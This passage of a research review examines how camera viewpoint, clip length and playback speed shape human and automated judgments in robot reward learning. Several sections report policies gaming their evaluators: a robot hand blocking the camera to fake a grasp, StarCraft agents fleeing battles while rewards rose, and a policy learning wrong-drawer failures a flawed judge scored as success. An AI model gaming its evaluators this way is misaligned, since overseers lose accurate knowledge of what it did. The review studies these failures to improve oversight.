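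### Automatic success detectors

Many robot systems use a classifier to judge from camera images whether the robot has completed its task. Engineers have long expected policies to exploit such classifiers. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can reach situations unlike those in the classifier's training data and receive credit for a success that never happened. Its remedy is to have the user label a modest number of situations during training. *SERL* (2024) instead describes adding every situation the policy visits to the classifier's training set as an example of failure.

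Designers can also prepare a classifier for near misses before the policy starts learning. For *PAKT* (2026), the researchers collected about 3,000 images of failure and 1,500 of success per task. They deliberately included failures that look like success, such as a computer memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. They consider these examples important for reducing false positives.

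*RoboReward* (2026) describes a similar problem in general-purpose models that judge robot videos. They understand a scene overall but cannot reliably tell whether a grasp is secure, or whether an object is resting on a surface or hovering above it. In the hovering case, as with OpenAI's robot hand, a small gap decides whether the robot succeeded. But these models made their errors while scoring recorded videos, and no policy had learned to cause them.

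Luo and colleagues measured what happens when a policy trains against a flawed vision-based reward model. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and rewarded it using Robometer, a model that estimates success from eight video frames. The simulator recorded which drawer the robot actually opened.

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. As a control, the researchers trained the same initial policy on the simulator's true record of task completion. This raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Robometer's scoring was therefore responsible for most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

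The result also held on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on true completion.

The usual checks would have missed this. The success rate was rising, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so only 54% of the time, little better than chance. The many obvious failures raised the overall figure and hid how poorly Robometer detected wrong-drawer failures.

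The study is relevant because it had a true record of the outcome, repeated training runs and a control without the flawed judge. The published account of OpenAI's robot has none of these. However, the wrong drawer was in plain view, so the study does not show a camera exploit, and it involved no human raters.

### What case reports can and cannot show

OpenAI's single clear report is enough to establish that this failure can happen, and it includes a plausible mechanism and an easy fix. But it cannot be used to estimate how often the failure happens, because the team did not state in its post how many policies it trained or how many of them behaved this way.

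Counting published cases would not produce a rate either. Dharna and colleagues invited researchers to send in stories in which AI surprised its creators, so their collection left out ordinary results. This makes exploits seem more common than they are. They also note that such stories usually spread by word of mouth, so it is hard to know how accurate they are. Other cases may go unreported because an engineer who spots a blocked view can simply move the camera. OpenAI mentioned its grasping robot in a blog post but left it out of the paper.

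The most successful exploits may also go undetected. Jakob Foerster, who contributed to the collection, describes agents trained to fight battles in StarCraft II. Their rewards were rising, and the team thought training was going well. The researchers discovered only when they looked at the behaviour that the agents were running out of the area they controlled, which left the fight to the game's built-in AI.

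In that case, reviewers could see the problem in the footage. When a robot exploits the camera angle, a researcher who reviews the same footage sees the same apparent grasp as the rater. To find the error, the researcher needs another angle, a touch sensor or an attempt to use the result. Published cases may therefore over-represent clumsy exploits, such as a hand that is visibly too large or a ball that stays on the table when the hand moves away.

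Other sensors do not always reveal the error. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) notes that a stalled joint leaves an obvious trace in a robot's movement data, while a cube placed 2 cm off target may leave almost none. To study such failures, the researchers disturbed a simulated robot's surroundings until it made real mistakes. They kept only the attempts that the robot's own check had marked as successful, then used the simulator's hidden record to separate the true successes from the false ones. The same approach would work with human raters. Researchers would show them clips from a simulator and count how many of the grasps they approved never touched the object.

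## Reward-learning experiments that varied what raters saw

A robot hand that blocks the camera is an extreme case, because in most labelling projects no policy has learned to mislead raters. Ordinary clips might still get different labels if they were longer, faster or filmed from another position, but few reward-learning experiments have tested this with human raters. One compared camera positions directly. The main evidence on clip length is still a few sentences from 2017, and nobody appears to have published a test of how playback speed affects preference labels.

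### Clip length in the 2017 experiments

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and clips of about 1.7 seconds for Atari games. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query.

Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, so the team kept them short. Judging time limited how short they could be, because raters needed a while to understand the situation even in very short clips. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length, and the team tried to pick the shortest length at which this was true. Hypothetically, if raters needed 3 seconds to grasp any pair, however short, cutting the clips from 1 second to a tenth of a second would save no time and discard most of the evidence.

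*RoboGaze* (2026) reports a similar pattern for much longer videos. People who marked errors in computer-generated robot videos took five to six times as long over a one-minute clip as over a ten-second one. They took about 24 times the length of the video, a far slower pace than the 2017 raters', because they replayed each clip and timed events to a tenth of a second.

All of this concerns the effort of labelling. The 2017 paper does not break down its results by clip length or report whether raters preferred a different kind of behaviour when clips were longer.

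The paper's other test of length used single frames instead of clips. On the robot tasks, reward models trained on single-frame comparisons did much worse and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. But the labels in this test were synthetic. A program, not a person, chose whichever frame had the higher true reward. The test therefore shows that a single frame carries less information about the reward than a clip does, even when the judge makes no mistakes. A person would also be unable to tell from a still frame how fast anything is moving.

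Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, is the best candidate for a failure caused by short clips. With human labels the agent never learned to beat the first level, and the team suspected that short clips were confusing and hard to evaluate. It fits this explanation that with synthetic labels on clips of the same length, the agent eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The clips therefore contained enough information for a program with access to the score. However, the human result comes from a single training run, and the team lists other possible reasons why human labels did slightly worse in several games, such as mistakes, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling. The paper reports no Qbert run with longer clips, which would have tested the explanation directly.

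Human labels sometimes worked better than synthetic labels. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, so the agent could start learning before it was able to pass one. Human labels also did better with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

### Instructions and the wording of the question

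The Ant result shows that labels depend on what raters are told as well as on what they see. The appendix to the 2017 paper prints the contractors' instructions in full. Besides the rules already described, such as judging only what the clip shows, they include these:

- Play the Atari game for five minutes before rating, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about.
- Ignore how the agent got into its situation, for instance whether it has more lives or has reached a later level.
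- Avoid "can't tell" unless you are truly confused.
- Rank an arm that is near its target for part of the clip and far away for the rest below one that stays at an intermediate distance throughout.

The five minutes of play give raters context that the clips leave out. The rules, however, exclude context by requiring raters to judge only the clip and ignore what happened before it or might happen after it. Taken literally, they forbid a rater to mark down a car that is about to hit a wall. They encourage raters to judge by partial return, as the standard formula assumes.

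The 2017 raters had to select the clip "in which better things happen", and an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggests that such wording affects labels. In the delivery game, one group of nine people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another nine answered "Which path do you prefer?" about the same pairs of three-move clips. The first question shifted labels towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and their labels moved only slightly towards regret, which could have been chance.

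The effect of rewording a preference question is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels to the game that sent the van to a random place, and asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would make people consider where each path ended up. Instead, the significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Labels that fit the formula better do not necessarily train a better agent. The researchers trained ten people to judge by partial return. Reward models fitted to these people's labels produced near-optimal behaviour less often than models fitted to untrained people's labels. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial return can reveal about the reward.

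### Later work on clip length

Many recent studies replace people with simulated raters, programs that calculate a label from the recorded reward. These programs don't use video, so video can't bias their labels. These experiments can show how a given error affects training, but not whether people make that error.

*SP3O* gives a theoretical reason to expect the best clip length to lie between the extremes. If raters can watch 3,000 time steps in total, they can compare 1,500 pairs of one-step clips or 30 pairs of 50-step clips. With one-step clips, the label depends heavily on the rater's guess about what happens next, and more labels don't correct a wrong guess. Longer clips make the label depend less on that guess, but they leave fewer pairs, so random variation grows. The best length depends on how badly raters guess, which the analysis takes as given.

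*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) builds several human failings into its simulated raters, following a 2021 benchmark called B-Pref. The raters make random mistakes, skip pairs in which neither clip is informative, and call close pairs equal. They are also short-sighted, giving each step less weight the further it is from the end of the clip. If every step back multiplies the weight by 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. The researchers assumed this preference for endings, though real raters may well share it.

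*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses human labels and also varies length, but not the length of what people watched. Its coefficient measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches people's. The researchers collected 118 preferences over full drives in a racing game, each 2,040 to 12,407 time steps long, then recalculated the coefficient from shorter pieces of the same drives. Pieces of at least 500 steps gave results comparable to the full drives. Using shorter pieces can therefore save computation, but the experiment doesn't show whether raters would have given the same labels if they had watched only those pieces.

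Recent studies that show people short clips mostly use clips about as long as those used in 2017. Raters in *STAIR* (2025) watched clips of about 1 second to choose the better one, and clips of about 2 seconds to decide whether both came from the same stage of a task. Raters in *CLARIFY* (2025) watched 1.5-second clips. In both papers, the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well and would have needed less time than a newcomer to understand a clip.

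Neither paper varied clip length for a given question, but fifty time steps took about 2 seconds to watch in *STAIR* and 1.5 seconds in *CLARIFY*. If a time step represents the same amount of simulated time in both, the *CLARIFY* clips played a third faster. Finding a simulated robot's natural playback speed requires looking up the length of a time step, so differences like this can arise without anyone choosing them.

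### Choosing which moments to show

Studies of summaries of agent behaviour vary the choice of clips more deliberately. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS by Amir and Amir, picks the moments when the agent's choice of action most affects its expected reward. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared such summaries with clips sampled by how often situations occurred. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used highlights of about 5 seconds each and removed points and remaining lives from the screen so that viewers had to judge the play.

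These experiments measure how well viewers understand an agent, and nobody labels pairs for training. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, participants had to match a summary to one of three agents shown in 20-second videos. The use of summaries is still relevant to the earlier example of policy X, which lost 40 points at a single step. Random one-second clips would nearly always miss that loss. A summary of critical moments would probably include it, but might lead viewers to overestimate how often X gets into trouble.

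### Pairs that look alike

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder it is for raters to choose between two clips when the behaviour in them is similar. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at five body heights and five tilts, then showed five people 105 pairs of videos, with a reference video of the ideal posture above each pair. The raters picked the video closer to the ideal or answered "can't decide", and took about 7 seconds per pair.

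For the most similar pairs, raters answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. All five raters could always decide once the difference exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale. That is a large gap, since by the paper's formula a robot in perfect posture differs by only 0.28 from one that walks 16 cm too high.

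These figures come from one set of videos, and another camera could have changed them. A tilt of a few degrees is much easier to see from the side than from the front. (The paper's learning experiments, which show that the method needs fewer labels than its rivals, used simulated raters.)

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when people compared clips of simulated robots, for example to decide which one ran faster. Human labels matched the true reward less often when the difference in reward was smaller. They also showed mathematically that selecting the pairs on which several reward models disagree, as the 2017 software did, makes this mismatch worse. Christiano and colleagues had found that in some tasks this method worked less well than picking pairs at random.

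Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models favours clips with similar total rewards because of the shape of the Bradley-Terry formula. If two clips' true totals are equal, a model that misjudges the gap by 1 point predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer one of them, instead of 50%. If the true gap is 4 points, the same error only moves the prediction from 98% to 95% or 99%. The models' predictions therefore differ most for near-ties, and the software sends those pairs to the raters.

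The same arithmetic applies to display effects. Suppose the camera angle makes one clip look half a point better than it is. If the two clips are equally good, the chance that the rater picks that clip rises from 50% to 62%. If the other clip is 4 points better, the chance that the rater picks the better clip falls only from 98% to 97%. A project that selects near-ties therefore selects the pairs that a misleading camera angle influences most.

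The simulated raters in *S-EPOA* would not reveal this problem. They answer at random when two attempts have nearly equal returns, so their errors have no consistent direction.

### What raters overlook in a full recording

Showing raters the whole attempt gives them the missing context, but also more details they can overlook. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to each compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved a can into a bin. The interface followed the 2017 design. Participants took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair, and then explained their decisions while watching a recording of their screen.

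Participants overlooked less noticeable details and changed their standards as they went along. One at first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it would then probably fail to pick the can up. After seeing a robot knock the can over and still grasp it, he changed the priority he gave to collisions. The order of the clips can therefore affect the labels, since a rater who had seen that attempt first might have judged the earlier pairs differently.

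Participants also said they would consider power use and contact force if they had the information, although neither is visible on video. The 2017 team had dropped the torque penalty from its robot tasks for a similar reason. That made the tasks fairer to the method, but people may care how hard a robot pushes even when they can't see it.

Lyu and colleagues then built an interface that marks key frames, highlights unusual features of each attempt, adjusts the order of the pairs and gives raters feedback on their consistency. They compared it with the conventional interface in an experiment with 42 people, who labelled 105 pairs each. The new interface made labels significantly more consistent without a significant increase in mental effort, though raters took longer. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Some of the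 added consistency may come from raters judging by whichever features the software highlights.

### The same drives from different viewpoints

The study by de Heuvel and colleagues comes closest to directly testing how viewpoint affects preference labels. Thirty-one participants each compared the same 25 pairs of drives, in which a robot drove past a person, once in a virtual reality headset, once on video from above and once on video from the person's position. The order of the three displays was random.

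Participants chose the same drive in virtual reality and in the overhead video 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Agreement was 68.6% between virtual reality and the first-person video, and 67.0% between the two videos.

Almost a third of the labels differed between displays, but some of that disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, and all of it could be. The researchers did not ask anyone to judge the same pairs twice on the same display, so the effect of the display can't be separated from inconsistency. If people have a favourite in each pair and pick it 80% of the time on any display, two sets of answers will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases and differ in 32%.

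The direction of the changes is more informative, because random inconsistency should not favour one kind of drive. When participants switched preference between displays, they tended to prefer shorter and straighter drives on video than in virtual reality, sometimes with the robot passing closer to the person. They also tended to prefer straighter drives in the overhead video than in the first-person one. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because they had not controlled how the two drives in each pair differed.

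They then trained a policy on the labels from each display and ran it in 1,000 random scenes. The learned reward made up 20% of the training signal, and the ordinary navigation reward made up the rest.

| Labels used in training | Path length | Travel time | Deviation from a direct route | Closest distance to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 4.9 m | 9.6 s | 2.2 m² | 1.33 m |
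| Overhead video | 4.9 m | 9.7 s | 1.8 m² | 1.20 m |
| First-person video | 5.4 m | 11.0 s | 3.4 m² | 1.28 m |
| None | 4.9 m | 9.8 s | 2.1 m² | 1.25 m |

The policy trained on overhead labels took the most direct route and passed 13 cm closer to the person than the one trained in virtual reality, which matches the shift in the labels. Participants also preferred straighter drives in the first-person video than in virtual reality, but the policy trained on those choices took the longest route. Each display had only one policy, so chance in training may explain this mismatch and part of the other differences.

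The comparison between the two videos is the best test of viewpoint, because virtual reality also adds depth and immersion. In that comparison, the labels and the policies differ in the same direction, which is suggestive evidence that an overhead camera makes raters favour more direct driving. The experiment needs to be repeated with a same-display control.

### Ratings from above and from the pavement

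In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) collected ratings instead of choices, which makes it possible to see whether a viewpoint changes all scores equally. Twenty-four people watched a robot drive between two groups of pedestrians in a virtual scene. They saw it from overhead, from the position of the nearest pedestrian (whom the robot passed at 0.95 metres) and from that of the farthest (2.53 metres). They rated how sociable and how disturbing the robot seemed on seven-point scales.

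The robot seemed more disturbing from close by. Average disturbance was 2.74 from the nearest position, 2.26 from overhead and 2.23 from the farthest. The difference between the nearest and overhead views was statistically significant and a little under half a standard deviation. Sociability did not differ significantly between the two views.

The viewpoint changed the gap between two behaviours' scores, which is what matters most for preference labels. The study included a conventional navigation program and a learned one that changed lanes earlier. From overhead, their sociability scores were almost equal, at 3.90 for the conventional program and 3.99 for the learned one. From the nearest position, they were 3.15 and 3.50. A head nod towards the viewer made a bigger difference, raising the learned program's score from 3.50 to 4.48 at the nearest position but leaving it at 3.99 from overhead.

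A rater watching through an overhead camera might therefore see no reason to prefer a robot that nods, while a pedestrian beside it would. The researchers tested the differences at the near position without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they did not test whether those differences changed between viewpoints. The nod also differed slightly between views, because the robot aimed it at whichever pedestrian's position the viewer occupied.

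The camera can also affect how fast something appears to move. In *How much do you perceive this* (2019), people compared the walking speed of virtual humans filmed from different positions. On one question, 14% saw no difference in speed and 85% singled out one camera; on another, 28% saw no difference and 71% singled out one camera. Apparent speed may decide the label in a task such as making a simulated robot run as fast as possible.

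### Live robots, recorded robots and playback speed

Experiments comparing live robots with recordings suggest that video preserves broad impressions but weakens subtle ones. According to *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019), earlier work by Woods and colleagues found strong general agreement between people's reactions to a robot approaching them in person and on video. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people watched seven versions of a robot arm's movement that differed in timing, and rated them both live and on video. Timing changed how lifelike and intelligent the live robot seemed. On video the effects were weaker and none of these overall scores changed significantly, though ten people are too few to rule out moderate effects. If the result holds more widely, raters who watch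 video will call more pairs a tie when the robots differ only in timing.

Researchers have also varied how fast the robot itself moves. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), 40 people judged motions that changed speed. A robot that started fast and then slowed down scored highest on competence, confidence and naturalness. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) reports a web experiment with 930 people, who were almost evenly divided between slow and fast movements.

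Neither experiment changed the playback speed. If nothing in the picture moves at a familiar pace, such as a person walking or an object falling, viewers cannot tell a video played at double speed from one of a robot moving twice as fast. Raters may then reward or punish a speed that the robot never had, and the even split among the 930 people gives little basis for predicting which. A simple test would be to have the software show the same pairs to different raters at different speeds and count how many choices change.

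## Psychological experiments on how long people watch

Psychologists have varied viewing time for decades in studies of first impressions, eyewitnesses, and pleasant and unpleasant experiences, with results that seem to disagree. Strangers judge a person's manner about as well from half a minute of footage as from five minutes, but witnesses usually recognise a face better after a longer look. The length of an experience makes little difference to how good or bad people rate it.

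Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Studies of first impressions and eyewitnesses measure accuracy by comparing people's answers with an outside standard, such as whether a speaker was lying. Studies of pleasant and unpleasant experiences measure liking, which has no correct answer. A preference label involves both, because a rater has to see what the robot did and then decide how good it was.

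### Thin slices of behaviour

A thin slice is a short sample of someone's behaviour that researchers show or play to strangers. Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, combined 38 results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. In a typical study, judges saw or heard up to five minutes of a teacher, a therapist or someone who might be lying, and rated qualities such as warmth or competence. The researchers running the study then correlated these ratings with an outcome, such as students' evaluations of the teacher.

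The average correlation was .39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. For an outcome that applies to half of the people judged, that is like sorting about 70% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Longer samples did not clearly improve the predictions:

| Total exposure to each person | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 7 | .33 |
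| 30 to 60 seconds | 7 | .44 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 16 | .39 |
| 2 to 3 minutes | 1 | .24 |
| 3 to 4 minutes | 3 | .39 |
| 4 to 5 minutes | 4 | .45 |

The studies in the table also differ in their people and outcomes, so comparing them is a weak test of the effect of length. The gap between the shortest and longest exposures is .12, with a standard error of about .10 estimated from the spread of the results. The data are therefore compatible with either no benefit or a large benefit from longer samples.

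Cutting short samples from the same recordings is a better test. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* reports five studies that did this with five-minute videos and six kinds of nonverbal behaviour. Measurements from a single minute predicted other variables somewhat less well than measurements from the full video. For five of the six behaviours, measurements from the first two minutes predicted almost as well as those from the full video.

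Some of the outcomes in the 1992 meta-analysis were other people's impressions. "Teaching effectiveness", for example, could mean students' ratings, so a correct prediction showed that a brief impression agreed with a longer one. Lie detection studies had a more reliable standard because the experimenters knew who was lying. The average correlation in those studies was lower, at .31, but again did not depend significantly on how long people watched.

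The meta-analysis also measured the accuracy of groups by comparing the judges' combined ratings with the outcome. The median study had 37 judges. Combining ratings cancels out many individual mistakes, but a preference label often comes from one person, whose accuracy may depend more than a group's on how much they see.

Some qualities probably show more quickly than others. Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that people recognise anger, fear and dominance quickly because doing so helped them survive, and that reliability and humour are harder to detect. They offer this explanation tentatively and did not test it in their analysis. In *Half a Minute*, a later study of much briefer clips, they found that strangers' ratings of teachers' enthusiasm, attentiveness and warmth predicted students' end-of-semester evaluations.

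Even these studies mostly used longer clips than reward learning does. Only one result in the meta-analysis came from less than 20 seconds of material, and it used an estimated 3.5 seconds of speech. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence on whether raters become less accurate when a project cuts its clips from ten seconds to one. People can recognize some qualities in less than a second, though. Ambady and Rosenthal cite work in which people identified emotions fairly accurately after 375 milliseconds.

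### How long a face is in view

In a typical eyewitness experiment, people watch a staged crime and later look for the culprit in a line-up of photographs. Some line-ups contain the culprit and others contain only innocent people. A witness can therefore fail to identify the culprit or pick someone innocent.

*A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* describes an experiment by Memon and colleagues in which 164 people watched a video of a robbery that showed the culprit's face clearly for either 45 or 12 seconds. People who had the longer view identified the culprit more often. They also made fewer false identifications, according to *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025).

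Moore and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bornstein and colleagues that found a reliable benefit from longer exposure. On average, people were correct 66% of the time after longer exposures and 53% after shorter ones. Extra time helped more when the initial exposure was short.

Individual experiments differ on which kind of error longer viewing prevents. *Diagnosing eyewitness identifications with reaction time-based concealed information test* reports two experiments in which people tried to recognise a thief and a victim. In the larger one, people who had watched for longer were better at rejecting line-ups that did not contain the person they were looking for, with effect sizes of .27 for the thief and .24 for the victim (on a scale like a correlation's). When the person was in the line-up, the effects were .13 and .10, and neither was statistically significant. The smaller experiment,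 with 47 people, showed no difference but was too small to rule one out.

Moore and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found little benefit from longer exposure. They showed 1,055 children and adults a theft in a virtual reality headset, with the two culprits on view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Among adults, 17% identified the culprit after the short exposure and 24% after the long one. Each figure has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The figures were 12% and 13% for younger children, and 17% and 16% for older children. Longer exposure did not significantly improve correct rejections either.

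Performance was poor in every group, perhaps because the scene gave viewers so much else to look at. They could turn their heads in any direction, so when the culprits were on view for 34 seconds, viewers may have studied their faces for less time than that. The headset may also have made the recording look less sharp than it was.

The results of these experiments seem to depend on how long a viewer can study the relevant detail. In the robbery experiment, the longer video was only about one and a half times as long as the shorter one, but it showed the face for almost four times as long. Similarly, a ten-second robot clip may show the point where the fingers touch the object for only half a second, and a longer clip would not help if a hand blocked the view of that point the rest of the time.

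Witnesses have to remember a face until they see the line-up, while raters usually answer within seconds. The effect of viewing time on labels may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

### Ratings that hardly depend on length

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, tested whether the length of an experience affects how people rate it. They showed 32 students six pleasant film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a long version and a short version, which was roughly the first third of the long one. Students moved a slider while watching to show how they felt at each moment, then rated the whole clip on a 100-point scale.

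Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised the average rating only from 50 to 53, which was not statistically significant. The students enjoyed the longer versions of two clips less, even though they had reported positive feelings for almost the whole time. For the unpleasant clips, the average discomfort rating rose from 55 to 65. But they reported on the slider that they felt worse as these clips went on, and length had no effect beyond that. The students did notice the difference in length, estimating that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

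Fredrickson and Kahneman use the term "duration neglect" for people's tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted when they judge it afterward. They propose that people remember an experience as a few snapshots instead of adding up every moment. In the best-known version of this idea, the peak-end rule, people judge an experience by averaging its most intense moment and its last one.

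An earlier experiment they describe shows how the peak-end rule can produce odd results. People read reports of another person's discomfort, recorded every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it contained the same discomfort and five more minutes of it. Adding the 4 raises the sum from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6.

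The same thing happened in an experiment with real discomfort. People held one hand in cold water for 60 seconds. They held the other in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial.

Later work supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports a special role for endings. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of .58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall ratings. The effect of duration was close to zero. But a plain average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well as the peak and the end did. For the unpleasant clips in the 1993 study, the end also added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers accounted for the peak, though the two were so similar that their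 effects were hard to separate.

Some attempts to find the peak-end rule in milder experiences have failed. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, that failed to replicate a finding that people are less satisfied with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three national samples on how people rate whole days. The time-weighted average of their feelings predicted these ratings best, and people largely ignored how the day ended.

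Raters may not follow the peak-end rule, because watching a robot stack blocks is more like receiving a small gift than like holding a hand in cold water. Raters also judge behaviour they observe, whereas most of these studies asked people about their own feelings. The findings closest to labelling are the one about another person's discomfort and a similar one in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, where people rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added.

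### Cutting a clip before a bad ending

An invented example shows what would happen if raters did follow the rule. Two robots each carry a cup to a table. The fast robot moves well but drops the cup in the last second, while the careful robot is slow and delivers it safely. A rater's impression in each second runs from −10 (very bad) to 10 (very good):

- Fast robot: 4, 6, 6, 5, −8
- Careful robot: 2, 3, 2, 2, 3

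Here the peak is the impression furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. This definition extends the rule beyond the 1993 clips, which were each either pleasant or unpleasant.

| What the clip shows | Robot | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four seconds | Fast | 21 | 5.25 | 5.5 |
| First four seconds | Careful | 9 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| All five seconds | Fast | 13 | 2.6 | −8 |
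| All five seconds | Careful | 12 | 2.4 | 3 |

A rater who sees only the first four seconds prefers the fast robot by every measure. If the clip includes the last second, a rater who follows the peak-end rule prefers the careful robot, while one who adds up or averages the moments still narrowly prefers the fast one. If the drop were worse, that rater would prefer the careful robot too.

Recording for longer after the drop would also change the result. Suppose the fast robot's clip includes two more seconds in which it stands still, each with an impression of 0. The clip's sum stays at 13 and its average falls to about 1.9, but its peak-end score rises from −8 to −4, even though the robot performed no better.

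### When a longer clip helps

Longer viewing adds little accuracy if every part of a recording shows much the same thing. Suppose judgments from one half-minute sample have a correlation of r with the outcome, and judgments from different samples of the same person have a correlation of c with each other. Averaging the judgments from n samples gives:

correlation with the outcome = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × c))

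If r is .33, the figure for the shortest slices, ten samples totaling five minutes raise the correlation to only .39 when c is .7, but to .62 when c is .2. Ambady and Rosenthal report that judgments from different slices of the same person are quite consistent, which would explain why the correlations in their table vary so little with slice length. Judgments of a walking robot's posture are probably consistent too, because a robot that leans to one side usually does so at every step.

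However, short clips usually miss rare events. If a robot drops things once a minute on average, at random times, the chance of seeing a drop is about 3% in a two-second clip, 39% in a 30-second clip, and over 99% in a five-minute clip. Viewers can therefore judge how smoothly a robot moves from a short clip, but they learn almost nothing about its reliability.

When people judge whether the robot succeeded, where the clip is cut matters more than how long it is. A two-second clip of a cup landing on the table is more useful than a minute of the robot carrying the cup. If success depends on a fine detail, such as whether the fingers have closed around the handle, the eyewitness studies suggest keeping that detail in view for longer. Pausing on the relevant frame might help as much as adding footage.

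Duration neglect causes a separate problem when the two clips in a pair have different lengths. The standard reward model adds up the reward in each clip, so twenty seconds of good behaviour earn twice as much reward as ten. Raters who neglect duration would find the clips equally good and split evenly between them. If the behaviour is the same throughout and each second earns 1 point, the model predicts that they will choose the longer clip more than 99.9% of the time. It can fit an even split only by setting the reward per second to zero. Clips of equal length avoid this problem, but projects that show whole attempts often cannot keep the lengths equal, because one robot finishes sooner than another.

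## Experiments on playback speed with ordinary viewers

Viewers can judge the person in a clip differently when it is slowed down, even if they know that the slower clip shows the same behaviour. To allow for this properly, they would have to notice the change in speed, work out how long the action really took, and then decide whether the person had time to intend it. Psychologists have tested each of these steps on students and other volunteers, and found that people make systematic errors at all of them.

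### Noticing a change of speed

*Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match* (de'Sperati and Baud Bovy, 2017) reports an experiment on how large a change in speed people notice. In it, 125 psychology students watched ten minutes of an international football match, with 25 students at each of five speeds (0.88, 0.96, 1, 1.04 and 1.12 times normal speed). The students expected questions about the match, so they had no reason to think about speed. Afterwards the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything strange, first in general and then in the colour, shape or motion. None of the 100 students who had watched an altered version mentioned its speed. Even when the experimenter asked about speed directly, their answers were no better than chance.

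In the last question, viewers had to choose between "too slow" and "too fast". The researchers used the answers to estimate a just-noticeable difference of 18%, roughly the change in speed people need to tell its direction with some reliability. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 10% to 73%, partly because the experiment included no change as large as 18%.

A stricter task measured the just-noticeable difference more precisely. A hundred of the students each judged 56 short segments of the match, played at speeds from 15% too slow to 15% too fast, and this time they knew the task was about speed. The just-noticeable difference fell to 9%. Students who knew more about football did no better, and in a control experiment with the other 25, adding the commentary made no clear difference.

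A rater deciding which robot did better is in a similar position to the students in the first experiment, and so could easily miss a 12% error in playback speed.

How well people judge speed also depends on what the clip shows. Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, found that viewers usually underestimated the speed of short clips. The average error was 2% for footage from a moving camera and 32% for physical motion without people, such as waves. Changing the display size or adding a soundtrack did not alter these errors. None of the clips showed a robot. Errors for a simulated robot may be closer to those for waves than to those for footballers, because most raters have no memory of how fast the robot should move.

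### How a long batch changes what looks normal

The order of the football segments also affected the just-noticeable difference, which was 7.5% for students who saw them in one order and 10.4% for those who saw them in reverse. The researchers suggest this may be because viewers adapt to the speeds they have just been watching.

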